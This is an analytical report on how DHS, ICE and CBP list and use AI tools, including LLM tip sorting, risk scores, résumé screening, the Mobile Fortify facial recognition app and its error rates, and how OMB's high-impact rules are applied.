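Government Executive used a 2024 baseline of 1,757 uses. That looks like an early count, because Martorana (2025), then the federal government's chief information officer, gave a figure of "more than 1,700" from 37 agencies in *AI in Action* on 15 January 2025. By 23 January, after more submissions came in, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The rise to 3,611 is 105% from the early count and 69% from the later one. The right figure to quote is 69%, since the 105% includes late submissions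 for 2024 as if they were growth in 2025.

Even 69% overstates the spread of AI, largely because of NASA, whose entries rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from a change in reporting to include research projects, not from a major change in use. Without NASA, the government-wide total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. Brookings thought that some of the remaining growth reflected both clearer instructions from OMB and a real expansion.

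DHS's inventory grew more slowly than the federal total, rising 30% from 183 entries in OMB's 2024 file to 238. The 183 figure matches neither the 158 active uses nor the 198 total from other counts, perhaps because OMB took its copy at a different time. DHS's share of all federal entries fell from 8.6% to 6.6%, and the department is not among the five agencies with the longest lists. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest, with 447 entries.

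Rankings like this one depend partly on how each agency groups its tools. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* combines entries when several components use the same commercial tool for the same single purpose, so its list is shorter than it would be with a separate entry for each component. The list still grew by 30.7%, to 315 entries, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*.

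DHS stands out more for the kind of AI it reports than for the amount. Its 55 high-impact entries are about 12% of the government's 445, nearly twice its share of all entries. Its share is even larger for uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. FedScoop counted 110 of these across the government in April 2026, and DHS had listed 49 in January. Unless DHS changed many labels in between, it made nearly half of these decisions.

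## What ICE's other new applications do

Besides facial recognition, ICE's additions to the January inventory include AI for sorting tips from the public, examining evidence, hiring staff and writing software. Hurricane Score is an older tool that ICE uses at a later stage, when it supervises people it has released. This section also covers CBP's social media tool because its entry describes in detail how a social media search works.

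| Tool | Input | What the AI does | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip processing | Tips submitted online | Summarizes and categorizes | English summary, suggested case category | Tip line analyst |
| Mobile device forensics | Data from phones | Helps search the data | Material relevant to a case | Investigator |
| Social media analysis (CBP) | Query about a person or threat | Detects and translates text, recognizes images | Possible matches, new contact details | CBP officer or analyst |
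| Hurricane Score | Details of a person's case | Estimates the risk of absconding | Score from one to five | ICE officer |
| Résumé screener | Résumés | Rates applicants | Score | Hiring staff |
| Coding assistant | Code, database questions, system metrics | Finds errors, drafts queries, analyzes metrics | Suggested code and analysis | Programmer |

### Sorting tips from the public

People can report suspected crimes and immigration violations to ICE through an online form. Since 2 May 2025, ICE has run these tips through a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to DHS's inventory entry for the tool, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model writes a short summary called a BLUF ("bottom line up front") and recommends a case category from a fixed list used by Homeland Security Investigations (HSI).

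The summary is always in English. If the tip is in another language, an analyst can click a button to translate the full description of the alleged violation, or may rely on the summary alone.

Palantir supplies the tool, which uses commercial language models. ICE has not trained the models on its own data, but they process the tips, including any personal information the tips contain.

DHS expects the tool to save analysts time and help them find tips in urgent categories sooner. That is plausible, but the entry has no figures for time saved or for how often analysts reject the suggested category. Hendrix includes the tool among five that raise concerns and notes that it helps ICE act on reports from the public more efficiently. A more accurate model would not reassure people who object to what ICE does with tips.

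In December 2025 ICE proposed changes to the tip form, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Law enforcement officers who submit tips would get new fields for the subject's citizenship, immigration history and criminal record. The model would then have less to work out from free text, but only in tips from officers.

Like Mobile Fortify, the tool was running before DHS posted its July 2025 revision but counts as an addition since then. The same is true of ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from criminal records, which ICE began using in June 2025 according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. The additions therefore don't all reflect growth in ICE's use of AI after the revision.

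### An invented tip in Spanish

Suppose a woman writes to ICE in Spanish that eight men work every day in a restaurant kitchen and sleep in a room above it. She adds, "El encargado tiene sus papeles." She means "the manager has their papers", that is, he has taken the workers' passports, which is a common sign of forced labor. But the sentence can also be translated as "the manager has his papers", which suggests that he is in the country legally.

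If the model gets this wrong, the analyst might see the summary "Restaurant manager with legal status employs and houses eight men." The model might then suggest a category for unauthorized employment instead of one for forced labor, assuming HSI's list has both.

The tool does not rate the urgency of tips separately, but ICE treats some categories as urgent, so a wrong category can do the same damage as a wrong rating. If forced labor is urgent and unauthorized employment is not, the eight men wait longer for help. Agents may also treat them as suspects when they arrive.

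An analyst who reads Spanish could catch the mistake by checking the original. One who doesn't would have to ask for the full translation, and has little reason to if the summary seems clear. The translation could also repeat the error, especially if the same model produces it.

A mistake in the other direction could send officers to someone's home on weak evidence. Suppose a man with a grudge writes that he heard his neighbor "might be" smuggling people. A summary that leaves out "heard" and "might be" turns a rumor into an allegation, and the model may put the tip in an urgent category. The fixed list prevents the model from making up a category, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

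ICE could measure these errors by having bilingual staff categorize a sample of tips without seeing the model's suggestions, then comparing the two sets of categories. DHS classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not have to report in the inventory whether anyone had run such a test.

### Searching phones and social media

FedScoop describes ICE's phone tool as reviewing mobile device data relevant to investigations, while Biometric Update writes that it concerns data extraction. Extraction means copying what is on a phone, and review means searching that copy. AI is likely to help most with review, since one phone can hold tens of thousands of messages and photos. Review software typically labels images, translates text and groups related messages so that an investigator can start with the most promising items. But the investigator may never open the rest, which may include evidence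 that clears the phone's owner.

Biometric Update sees the tool as part of a shift toward collecting and analyzing data during an encounter instead of afterward. That describes Mobile Fortify well, but "mobile device forensics" ordinarily means examining phones, often in a lab after agents have seized them, so the name is not evidence that agents search phones on the street. A better objection is that a phone also contains private information about everyone its owner talks to, and AI makes it practical to search all of it.

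Hendrix counts social media review among ICE's new applications, but the entry he quotes belongs to CBP. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* that ICE also uses open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources, to identify leads. ICE's software may work differently from CBP's.

*Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, CBP's entry in the DHS inventory, describes a tool that officers and analysts have used since January 2025 to run targeted queries. The tool detects and translates text, recognizes objects and images, and collects possible matches in one place. It can find accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not know about. An analyst then checks these against government records for "derogatory information", which could lead to further inspection of a traveler or count against admitting them.

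DHS says the tool saves analysts from running many separate searches. It lists only one potential error, mislabeling an object, and notes that an officer reviews all results. Linking a traveler to a stranger's account would be a more serious error. The analyst might then search government records for the stranger's phone number and find a criminal history that isn't the traveler's. Human review prevents this only if the analyst checks who owns the account as well as what it contains. A year after CBP started using the tool, DHS still listed its testing as in progress.

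DHS also answered "No" when asked whether the tool involves personal information, although the tool finds people's phone numbers and email addresses. The department may have thought the question covered only information in its own systems. Even so, the answer does not rule out a privacy risk.

Hendrix cites a former Biden administration official who told NBC News that the Trump administration was using social media surveillance tools in ways the previous administration had not intended. A tool's inventory entry doesn't necessarily change when an agency uses the tool on different targets.

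### Hurricane Score

The Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, the monitoring program that used Hurricane Score, had nearly 200,000 people enrolled in late 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Its tools include SmartLINK, a phone app that can track a person's location and match their face.

At periodic case reviews, an officer or analyst gave the model information about the person's case and conduct. DHS's *Hurricane Score*, the inventory entry, describes a "quasi-binomial" model that ICE developed itself and trained on inactive cases. Such a model is usually a form of logistic regression, which estimates a probability like this:

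p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here p is the estimated chance that the person will abscond, the x's are facts such as the number of past violations, and the b's are weights the model learned from old cases. "Quasi" means the model allows for more variation in the data than the standard version, which changes how certain the weights are but not the weights themselves. The entry doesn't give the cutoffs between the five scores, so a reader can't tell whether a four meant a 20% risk or a 70% risk.

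DHS wrote that the score could reveal patterns an officer might miss and make reviews more consistent. It acknowledged that a false positive could lead to stricter monitoring, but said officers treated the score as one factor among many.

False positives can outnumber correct warnings even when a model is fairly good. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people would abscond, and the model gives high scores to 70 of them and to 180 of the other 900. Then 180 of the 250 people with high scores, or 72%, would not have absconded. These numbers are hypothetical, and DHS published no real ones in the entry.

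The training data may also cause problems, because old cases reflect how closely ICE monitored people at the time and what it recorded as absconding. If officers recorded someone as an absconder because a notice went to the wrong address, the model was trained to treat that case as absconding.

The model also used age and sex. People could not appeal their scores. DHS selected a preset answer that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled out an appeal, but this answer does not specify which of the three applied.

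ICE had retired the tool by July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop she guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. She added that similar predictions from demographic and behavioral data had caused major controversies in other countries. Missing safeguards are a less likely reason for the retirement, because DHS had reported in January that the tool's testing, impact assessment, monitoring and training were complete. The retirement doesn't show what officers now use to judge the same risk.

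### Screening job applicants

In January 2026, ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to read résumés and score applicants. That month NBC News reported that an AI error had sent ICE recruits to field offices without proper training.

Futurism, summarizing NBC's report, explains that ICE had a short course for recruits with law enforcement experience and an eight-week academy for everyone else. An AI tool was supposed to read résumés and choose between the two. It flagged most new applicants for the short course because it treated the word "officer", which also appears in job titles such as "loan officer", as evidence of police experience.

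ICE noticed the problem in mid-fall 2025, more than a month into a rushed effort to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. It started reviewing résumés manually and called the affected recruits back for training, according to Police1. The account comes from anonymous officials, and the number of recruits involved is unknown, so *Incident 1343* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, describes the error as alleged. Gizmodo noted that the agent who fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis had been with ICE for ten years, so this screening could not have applied to him.

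FedScoop could not establish whether the tool NBC reported on was the one in the inventory. The dates suggest that it wasn't, since ICE found the error months before the listed tool's start date. The tools also did different jobs. The one NBC reported on chose a training course for each recruit, while the listed one scored candidates. However, the listed tool could be a later version of the one that failed, or its start date could be wrong. If the tools were separate, the one that failed may have been introduced and retired between inventories, and so never listed.

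ICE had retired the listed screener by July. Unlike Hurricane Score, the screener was still undergoing testing and an impact assessment in January, so ICE may have dropped it instead of completing the safeguards that OMB required by April. Wade Billings of the Theia Institute, a technology think tank, told FedScoop that such screeners can reproduce biases like ageism and racism. They also favor applicants who know how to write for the software.

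### Writing code and building more AI tools

ICE has not trained Palantir's coding assistant on agency data either. Critics have paid it less attention than Palantir's other tools, which is reasonable because a programmer can test its suggestions before using them. Database queries need the most care, because a faulty one can omit records and still return a list that looks complete.

ICE is also developing a platform called STELLA (Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents), on which its developers could build, test and run new AI tools. It would give them access to language models through ICE's cloud, along with security checks, activity logs and software that lets a model consult documents before it answers. The inventory lists it under the less revealing name "ICE Enterprise AI Assistant".

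ICE planned to first release STELLA in the summer of 2026, but the July revision still listed it as in pre-deployment. On 13 September, ICE wrote in response to a public records request from FedScoop that it was still finalizing the design and choice of models. It provided no accuracy or hallucination rates and did not name any AI vendors, Wilkinson reported.

ICE says it may update the existing entry for STELLA or add new ones once developers start using it. Separate entries would be more useful, because a tool for drafting memos and a tool for ranking people to arrest could run on the same software, and a single entry called "AI assistant" would not show the difference.

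### Joining ICE's data systems

In May 2024, HSI's intelligence office listed 115 systems and services that ICE staff could ask to use, including financial reports, social media and vehicle tracking. Biometric Update, describing a leaked copy of the list, stressed that staff got access to separate systems rather than a single master database. They combined the information in shared tools for mapping and analysis.

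ICE's chief data officer, Cairn Quiroga, said the agency aimed to have a platform for sharing data across the organization within five years, according to GovCIO Media's *ICE Targets Interoperable Data Platform Within Five Years*. The plan includes a "data mesh", in which separate systems keep their own data but follow common standards so that others can use it. ICE's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, linked the work to automating as many of the agency's business functions as possible. Quiroga cited as an early success an HSI tool that helps auditors digitize handwritten case information and flags items for review. She said it had reduced a backlog.

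Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that by October 2026 ICE had deployed 12 AI applications and was building a common data and AI layer across its enforcement systems. The 12 are hard to match to the inventory, since Wilkinson counted more than 40 uses that ICE was developing or already using in September. Kimery reported that software called MuleSoft links data from ICE's deportation branch, HSI and other agencies. In ICE's student visa program, according to a procurement notice on HigherGov, MuleSoft provides standard connections between systems, so programmers don't have to write new code each time another system needs the data in a different format.

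ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, reportedly for $30 million, as an addition to the Palantir case management system that the agency already used. The two systems share data and analytical tools, Biometric Update reported. In October 2026 ICE canceled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for a system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry software. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) reports that ICE's published justification gave no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir, and that problems from a 2022 audit of the visa records remained unresolved.

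According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the American Immigration Council argued in December 2025 that DHS and ICE were consolidating their AI rather than reducing it, even though DHS had marked some programs inactive. Consolidation can save officers from searching several systems and missing a record, but it can also spread errors. According to Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026), court records from a lawsuit in Maine show how ICE's data about a person can feed into CBP's border screening. In the restaurant example, if ICE stored and shared the mistaken summary, a border officer who never saw the Spanish original could later question one of the workers because of that summary.

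ICE has been more cautious about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. FedScoop reported that the agency's technology leaders were hesitant about them in the spring of 2026. But connecting databases can greatly expand what an officer sees about a person, even without AI. These connections don't have to be listed in an AI inventory, so much of ICE's data-sharing plan could go ahead without appearing in one.

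## How ICE's facial recognition works

According to ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the Mobile Fortify app on an ICE agent's phone takes the pictures and shows the results, but CBP's computers do the matching. The entry omits the order of the steps, the names of the databases and how long DHS keeps each scan.

Those details come mostly from a Privacy Threshold Analysis, a form DHS uses to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy review. 404 Media obtained the form through a public records request. DHS completed it in February 2025, about three months before ICE began using the app, so some details may have changed since.

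### One scan, step by step

To identify someone they have stopped, an agent photographs the person's face with an app that attaches the location to the picture. ICE neither lets people decline the scan nor gives them a privacy notice, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, which summarizes the privacy analysis. The app can also photograph an identity document so that software can read the text for further checks, according to the inventory.

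The phone sends the face picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. CBP built this system for the border, where Congress requires a biometric record of people entering and leaving the country, as DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) explains.

The matching software uses a neural network to turn the face into a template, which is a set of numbers, and scores how similar that template is to the stored ones. The network's developers have trained it so that two photos of the same person produce more similar numbers than photos of different people.

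If any score is high enough, CBP's system returns one or more possible matches. If no score is high enough, the agent can photograph the man's fingertips with the phone's camera. CBP submits these "contactless" fingerprints to the department's main biometric database, the Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT).

Fingerprints can identify someone the face search missed, but the privacy analysis doesn't describe using them to check a face match. If the face search links the man to a stranger's record, nothing prompts the agent to take the fingerprints that might reveal the mistake.

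According to the inventory, a match comes with "associated biographic information". The privacy analysis lists the person's name, date of birth, Alien Registration Number (which DHS assigns to noncitizens), family relationships, and possible citizenship and overstay status. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes user manuals that also list nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation.

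It is less clear who gets this treatment. According to the privacy analysis, the app shows biographic details if a face matches a photo on the "Fortify the Border Hotlist", but *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the legal advocacy group Just Futures Law, points out that DHS has not explained who is on that list. The guide also notes reports of the app showing agents that someone was a US citizen. The app may therefore show details for people who are not on the list, or the list may include citizens.

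According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, ICE told officers in a leaked email to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", which is one-to-many identification. DHS writes in the inventory, however, that the app is for "confirming individuals' identities", which sounds like one-to-one verification.

### Who does what

CBP runs the matching models, which ICE did not train, test or evaluate. ICE has no contract with NEC for the app and gets the company's technology through CBP, according to its inventory entry.

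ICE's inventory entry lists 20 May 2025 as the date the app became operational. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that DHS launched it around June, but outsiders may have learned of it late, since 404 Media first revealed it on 26 June. The inventory is the better source for the date.

ICE's entry describes what the app does for ICE agents and twice refers readers to CBP's entry for details of the models. Someone who read only ICE's entry would learn that the app uses facial recognition but not what data the developers used to train it.

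ICE can test the app even though it doesn't control the models. It could have agents photograph volunteers outdoors, some with photos in the databases and some without, and count the errors. The results would reflect the phones, the lighting and the agents' habits as well as the model. CBP could not get the same information from tests at airport gates. In the January inventory, ICE listed its pre-deployment testing as in progress.

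### Which databases a scan reaches

The app relies on two groups of databases. One holds the photos and fingerprints that CBP searches for a match. The other holds records about people, which the app can retrieve once a match provides a name or number.

According to Just Futures Law, the photos come from passports, visa applications, border crossings, airport screening and programs such as Global Entry, which speeds pre-approved travelers through border inspection. Many US citizens are therefore in the gallery. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that the Illinois lawsuit also lists Border Patrol systems among the databases searched.

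Published figures for the size of the gallery differ by a factor of six. ICE's user manuals give 200 million images, while Bloomberg Government found that the underlying databases contain more than 1.2 billion. Both figures may be right. IDENT alone has records on more than 270 million people, and a frequent traveler may have a dozen photos on file. The app might also search only some of the images. The risk of a false match depends on how many images a scan is compared with, and DHS has not published that number for a typical scan.

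The second group includes the FBI's main criminal records database and Nlets, a network through which states share driver's license and other records. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, lists both among the sources the app reportedly draws on. Just Futures Law says that CBP's systems can retrieve data from FBI, State Department and ICE deportation records, but that it is unclear whether the app can search the photos in them. According to the user manuals, data from LexisNexis, a commercial data broker, is "currently" not supported, which suggests that DHS was at least considering using it.

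The second group can cause errors even if the face match is correct. For example, a man may have become a citizen since DHS last updated his immigration record. Stanley cites a 2019 ruling in which a federal court found ICE's databases too unreliable to establish probable cause for detaining people.

DHS also wants to replace its separate biometric tools with a single system that can search faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its agencies. WIRED reported the plan in February 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A template from one company's algorithm generally doesn't work with another's, so DHS would have to rebuild old templates or write software to translate between systems. If the plan succeeded, DHS could check a single scan against more records.

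### How long DHS keeps a scan

The app does not store scans, but CBP keeps every photo and fingerprint for 15 years in the Automated Targeting System, a database it uses to assess travelers and cargo. These include scans of US citizens and scans that matched nobody. A photo from the app's first day at ICE could remain there until May 2040.

Stanley notes that CBP and the Transportation Security Administration promise to delete photos of citizens taken for face matching at airports, though this is only internal policy. Citizens whom agents scan on the sidewalk don't get that protection.

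DHS can keep some records longer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint* (2026), which argues against DHS in a lawsuit over the surveillance of protesters, cites the department's own privacy documents. These allow DHS to keep investigative intelligence for 30 years and records of people who match a watchlist for 75 years. The figures don't show how many Mobile Fortify scans fall into either category.

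Stored scans can also help DHS identify people later. According to the complaint, agents can upload a photo to the Automated Targeting System and search its records by face, as they would by name. They can also compile galleries of people with "derogatory" records, meaning information that made an agent suspicious. The first scan of a woman with no government photo might find no match, but it adds her face and location to the system. If DHS made the picture searchable, a second scan could link her to where agents first stopped her, even if they still didn't know her name.

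CBP might also use stored scans to improve its matching software. Biometric Update found inventory entries for traveler verification services that appear to use operational data to measure or adjust face matching. It asked whether that data includes scans of citizens, which is unclear from the entries.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, uses two error rates to evaluate one-to-many face search. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return a match. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return the right record.

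A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, so the right setting depends on the harm each error would cause.

There is a good argument for a strict threshold in Mobile Fortify, because an agent can still try fingerprints if the face search misses someone, but may question or detain the wrong person if it produces a false match. An agency under pressure to find more removable people might still prefer a looser setting. ICE's entry does not give the threshold.

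NIST (2020) also distinguishes identification, which uses a threshold, from investigation, which does not. An investigative search returns the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and a person then reviews them. If the person being searched for isn't in the gallery, all the candidates will be wrong. The privacy analysis allows for a scan that finds no match, so Mobile Fortify probably uses a threshold, even though its inventory entry describes the results as "possible matches".

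### NEC's results in NIST's tests

NEC's algorithms are among the most accurate that NIST has tested. An algorithm it submitted in January 2025 had the best score, an error rate of 0.07%, in a search of a gallery of 12 million people's mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. It also came first in two tests of ageing, one with border photos taken at least 10 years apart and the other with mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. It came second in the other five categories.

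The 0.07% error rate counts missed matches, about seven in every 10,000 searches for people who are in the gallery. NIST sets the false positive rate at 0.3% for this comparison, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. The same algorithm would therefore produce a false match in about 30 of every 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery. It would be wrong to call it "99.93% accurate" without mentioning these false matches.

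NEC may no longer lead NIST's one-to-many test. In August 2026 a competitor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it ranked first in most scenarios of the latest test, including all types of mugshot search. A lower ranking would not mean that NEC's software had become less accurate.

The app's accuracy depends on which NEC algorithm CBP uses. In NIST's 2020 report, one NEC algorithm missed twenty times as many matches as another but created templates much faster. ICE's inventory entry names the company but not the version. CBP could be using the January 2025 algorithm, an older one or a version that NEC never submitted to NIST, so the best published score may not apply to the app.

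### Why a street scan is harder

Photo quality makes a large difference even in tests. NEC's *NIST Validation* gives results from 2022 for a single algorithm at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The algorithm missed 0.17% of matches when searching with mugshots and 1.2%, about seven times as many, with webcam photos.

Stanley quotes a NIST description of further problems with border photos: travelers turned away from the camera, strong background light, poor resolution and other people standing behind the subject. Agents' phones may have better cameras than border booths, but agents have less control over the other conditions. A man on the street might be moving, wearing a hat or looking away to avoid being scanned.

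Bad photos mostly cause missed matches, but they can also lead to false ones if agents scan again, because each new picture gives the software another chance to match the person to a stranger. An agent who keeps scanning until the app returns a name will therefore get more false matches than the single-scan rate suggests.

Ageing has a similar effect because a person's current face may look different from an old visa photo. ID Tech Wire reports that NIST found misses increase with the time between photos. NEC did well on ageing in NIST's tests, but those tests used better pictures than an agent is likely to get.

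Stanley writes that studies consistently find face recognition less accurate for people with darker skin and for women. An average false match rate can therefore look acceptable even though the rate is much higher for some of the people agents stop.

The size of the gallery, the set of images being searched, may matter most for accuracy. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined one-to-many search in airports, where the gallery can be as small as one flight's passengers. Good results with a gallery that small are weak evidence that a search through hundreds of millions of images would be accurate.

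A simple formula shows why. If f is the chance that a comparison of two different people passes the threshold, and N is the number of images in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose a threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.3% with 12 million images, as in NIST's mugshot test if each person has one photo. Then f is about one in four billion. At the same threshold, the chance of a false match rises to about 5% with 200 million images and 26% with 1.2 billion.

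This is not an estimate for Mobile Fortify. The formula treats every comparison as independent, which isn't true if one person has many photos, and some software adjusts its scores for the size of the gallery. CBP can also raise the threshold to compensate.

### An example with 100,000 scans

Suppose agents scan 100,000 people. A strict threshold falsely matches 0.1% of the people who are not in the gallery and misses 10% of those who are. A loose threshold falsely matches 1% and misses 4%. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of the app. If nobody scanned were in the gallery, the strict threshold would produce 100 false matches and the loose one 1,000.

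The table shows what happens when some of the people are in the gallery.

| People in the gallery | Threshold | Correct matches | Missed matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Strict | 72,000 | 8,000 | 20 | 0.03% |
| 80,000 | Loose | 76,800 | 3,200 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | Strict | 1,800 | 200 | 98 | 5% |
| 2,000 | Loose | 1,920 | 80 | 980 | 34% |

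The last column comes from this formula, where p is the share of scanned people who are in the gallery, a is the false positive rate and m is the miss rate:

share wrong = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − m)]

With the loose threshold, the software has the same error rates in both cases. But when only 2,000 people are in the gallery, a third of the matches are wrong because there are so few correct ones. Switching to the strict threshold would lose 120 correct matches and prevent 882 false ones.

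Which case is closer to Mobile Fortify depends on what CBP searches. Passport and visa photos cover a large part of the population, so most people agents scan may well be in the full set of databases. A search limited to a hotlist would be more like the case with 2,000, especially if agents scanned everyone they met instead of only people they had reason to suspect.

The example leaves out people who are in the gallery but match someone else's record, such as a brother's. In a very large gallery, these false matches could outnumber those in the table. The example also counts all false matches equally, although matching a citizen's passport photo would have very different consequences from matching the record of someone with a deportation order.

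To calculate the real figures, an outsider would need the two error rates for street photos and the share of scanned people who are in the gallery. ICE's entry gives none of these, and a count of scans or matches can't replace them. Reported misidentifications show that errors happen, but not how often they happen.

### Clearview AI and ICE's other face search services

Homeland Security Investigations also pays for Clearview AI, a commercial service that compares faces with images the company has collected from the public web. It signed a $9.2 million contract in September 2025 for access to more than 50 billion images, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The stated purpose is "identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects".

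An investigator might use Clearview to search social media or company websites for a face from a seized video. Clearview typically returns similar pictures with links to where they appeared. The investigator then has to work out the person's name from the linked page, which may give the wrong name or name somebody else in the photo. A government passport record is a much more reliable source for a name.

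Clearview can find people who have never given DHS a photo. This is its advantage and also the main objection to it, because someone can end up in the gallery after a friend posts a picture from a party. The gallery is more than 40 times as large as the 1.2 billion images behind Mobile Fortify. At the one-in-four-billion rate from the earlier example, a search of 50 billion images would return about 12 false matches. Clearview uses its own algorithm and settings, so the real number could be much lower, but investigators still need to confirm a result with other evidence.

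CBP has a smaller Clearview contract. CBP's *Statement of Work* (2026) covers 15 licenses for one year at $225,000, with access to more than 60 billion images. Border Patrol intelligence staff would use them to analyze networks and vet people. Clearview must send CBP a monthly count of each user's searches, which the inventory doesn't require.

Local police who have agreed to help enforce immigration law can scan faces with a separate app, the ICE Task Force Module. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* describes an internal DHS document on the app. The app searches more than 250 million DHS and State Department records, then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a code to use when contacting ICE for more information.

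Local officers see less personal data than ICE agents do, which is better for privacy. But without a name, age or photo, they can't tell when a record clearly belongs to someone else. An ICE employee would have to catch the error after the officer called.

It is uncertain how widely police use the app. The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, but 404 Media wrote in June 2026 that it was unclear when or whether ICE would distribute the app. The title of Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) is more definite. The roughly 1,220 agencies in the program for which ICE designed the app could get access, but they do not necessarily have it.

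ICE also uses face software for evidence and for monitoring people it has released. The table compares these tools with the search services.

| Tool | User | Source of the face | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | ICE or CBP agent | Phone photo | Government photos | Possible matches and biographic details |
| Task Force Module | Local police officer | Phone photo | DHS and State Department records | Instruction or reference code |
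| Clearview AI | ICE investigator | Photo from an investigation | Images from the web | Similar images and their sources |
| Video Analysis Tool | ICE investigator | Video evidence | Federal databases, in a later search | Cropped faces |
| SmartLINK | Person under ICE supervision | Photo taken at check-in | The person's own stored photo | Match or no match |

SmartLINK's face check is the least likely to confuse someone with a stranger, because it makes only one comparison. It is more likely to reject the right person, who might then appear to have missed a check-in. A stricter threshold would cause more of these rejections, so a threshold that protects people whom agents scan with Mobile Fortify could harm people who use SmartLINK.

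## Deciding whether a tool is high-impact

DHS rated Mobile Fortify high-impact but not ELITE, the Palantir tool that extracts addresses for ICE's deportation officers. Only high-impact tools need the full set of safeguards, such as testing and appeals. DHS rates its own tools, using criteria from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum usually cited as M-25-21.

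### The definition and the presumed uses

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety, access to important services or certain other interests. ICE and CBP decisions often have obviously serious effects, since an arrest takes away someone's liberty. Disputes about their tools are mostly about how much officers depend on the AI.

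OMB also lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers law enforcement uses, including biometric identification, social media monitoring, digital forensics, location tracking and risk assessments about individuals. Another covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the United States, including those related to asylum and detention. A separate category covers one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces, even outside law enforcement. A tool that fits none of these categories can still be high-impact if it meets the definition.

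### How an agency rules a tool out

An agency can still decide that a tool in one of these categories is not high-impact. An "appropriate agency official" must document the decision and notify the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it at any time but doesn't have to approve it first.

The agency must also publish a summary of each decision and its justification, as far as law and governmentwide policy allow. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to do this. M-25-21 is less clear about whether OMB sees every decision. Under the main text, agencies submit them on request, but a table at the end requires agencies to report all of them.

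In January 2026, 46 active uses in the DHS inventory had the label "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". DHS includes its justification for the label in at least some entries. FedScoop found that DHS gave much the same reason for most of the 46: the AI supports a decision without being the principal basis for it.

Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that OMB's definition of high-impact is "a pretty high definitional bar." A tool can influence officers a good deal without meeting it, so DHS's ratings are partly a result of OMB's wording. Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, was more critical of DHS, calling its entries "jarring to see" because of both the ratings and the lack of listed safeguards.

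### What counts as "a principal basis"

M-25-21 doesn't define "a principal basis", and different passages support different readings.

The list of presumed high-impact uses is confusing because OMB limits it to AI that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", which is already half of the definition of high-impact. Read literally, this limit requires an agency to settle the hard question, whether its tool is a principal basis, before the presumption applies. The presumption would then establish only that the effects are serious, which hardly anyone disputes for an arrest. An agency that saw its tool as only supportive could label it "not high-impact" and skip the written decision.

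DHS labeled ELITE "presumed high-impact" and then decided it was not high-impact because its output is not a principal basis for decisions. Under the literal reading, the presumption would never have covered ELITE. DHS's approach is better for the public because it requires a written reason.

It also fits a footnote where OMB explains that AI can be part of a decision "pipeline" in a listed category without being high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. The footnote makes sense only if a tool can belong to a category before anyone has determined whether its output is a principal basis.

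The footnote helps agencies that want to argue a tool isn't high-impact. Critics can cite the main text, where OMB writes that a high-impact rating is "possible whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency therefore can't rule out a tool simply because an officer makes the final decision. But "possible" doesn't mean that every tool with a human reviewer is high-impact.

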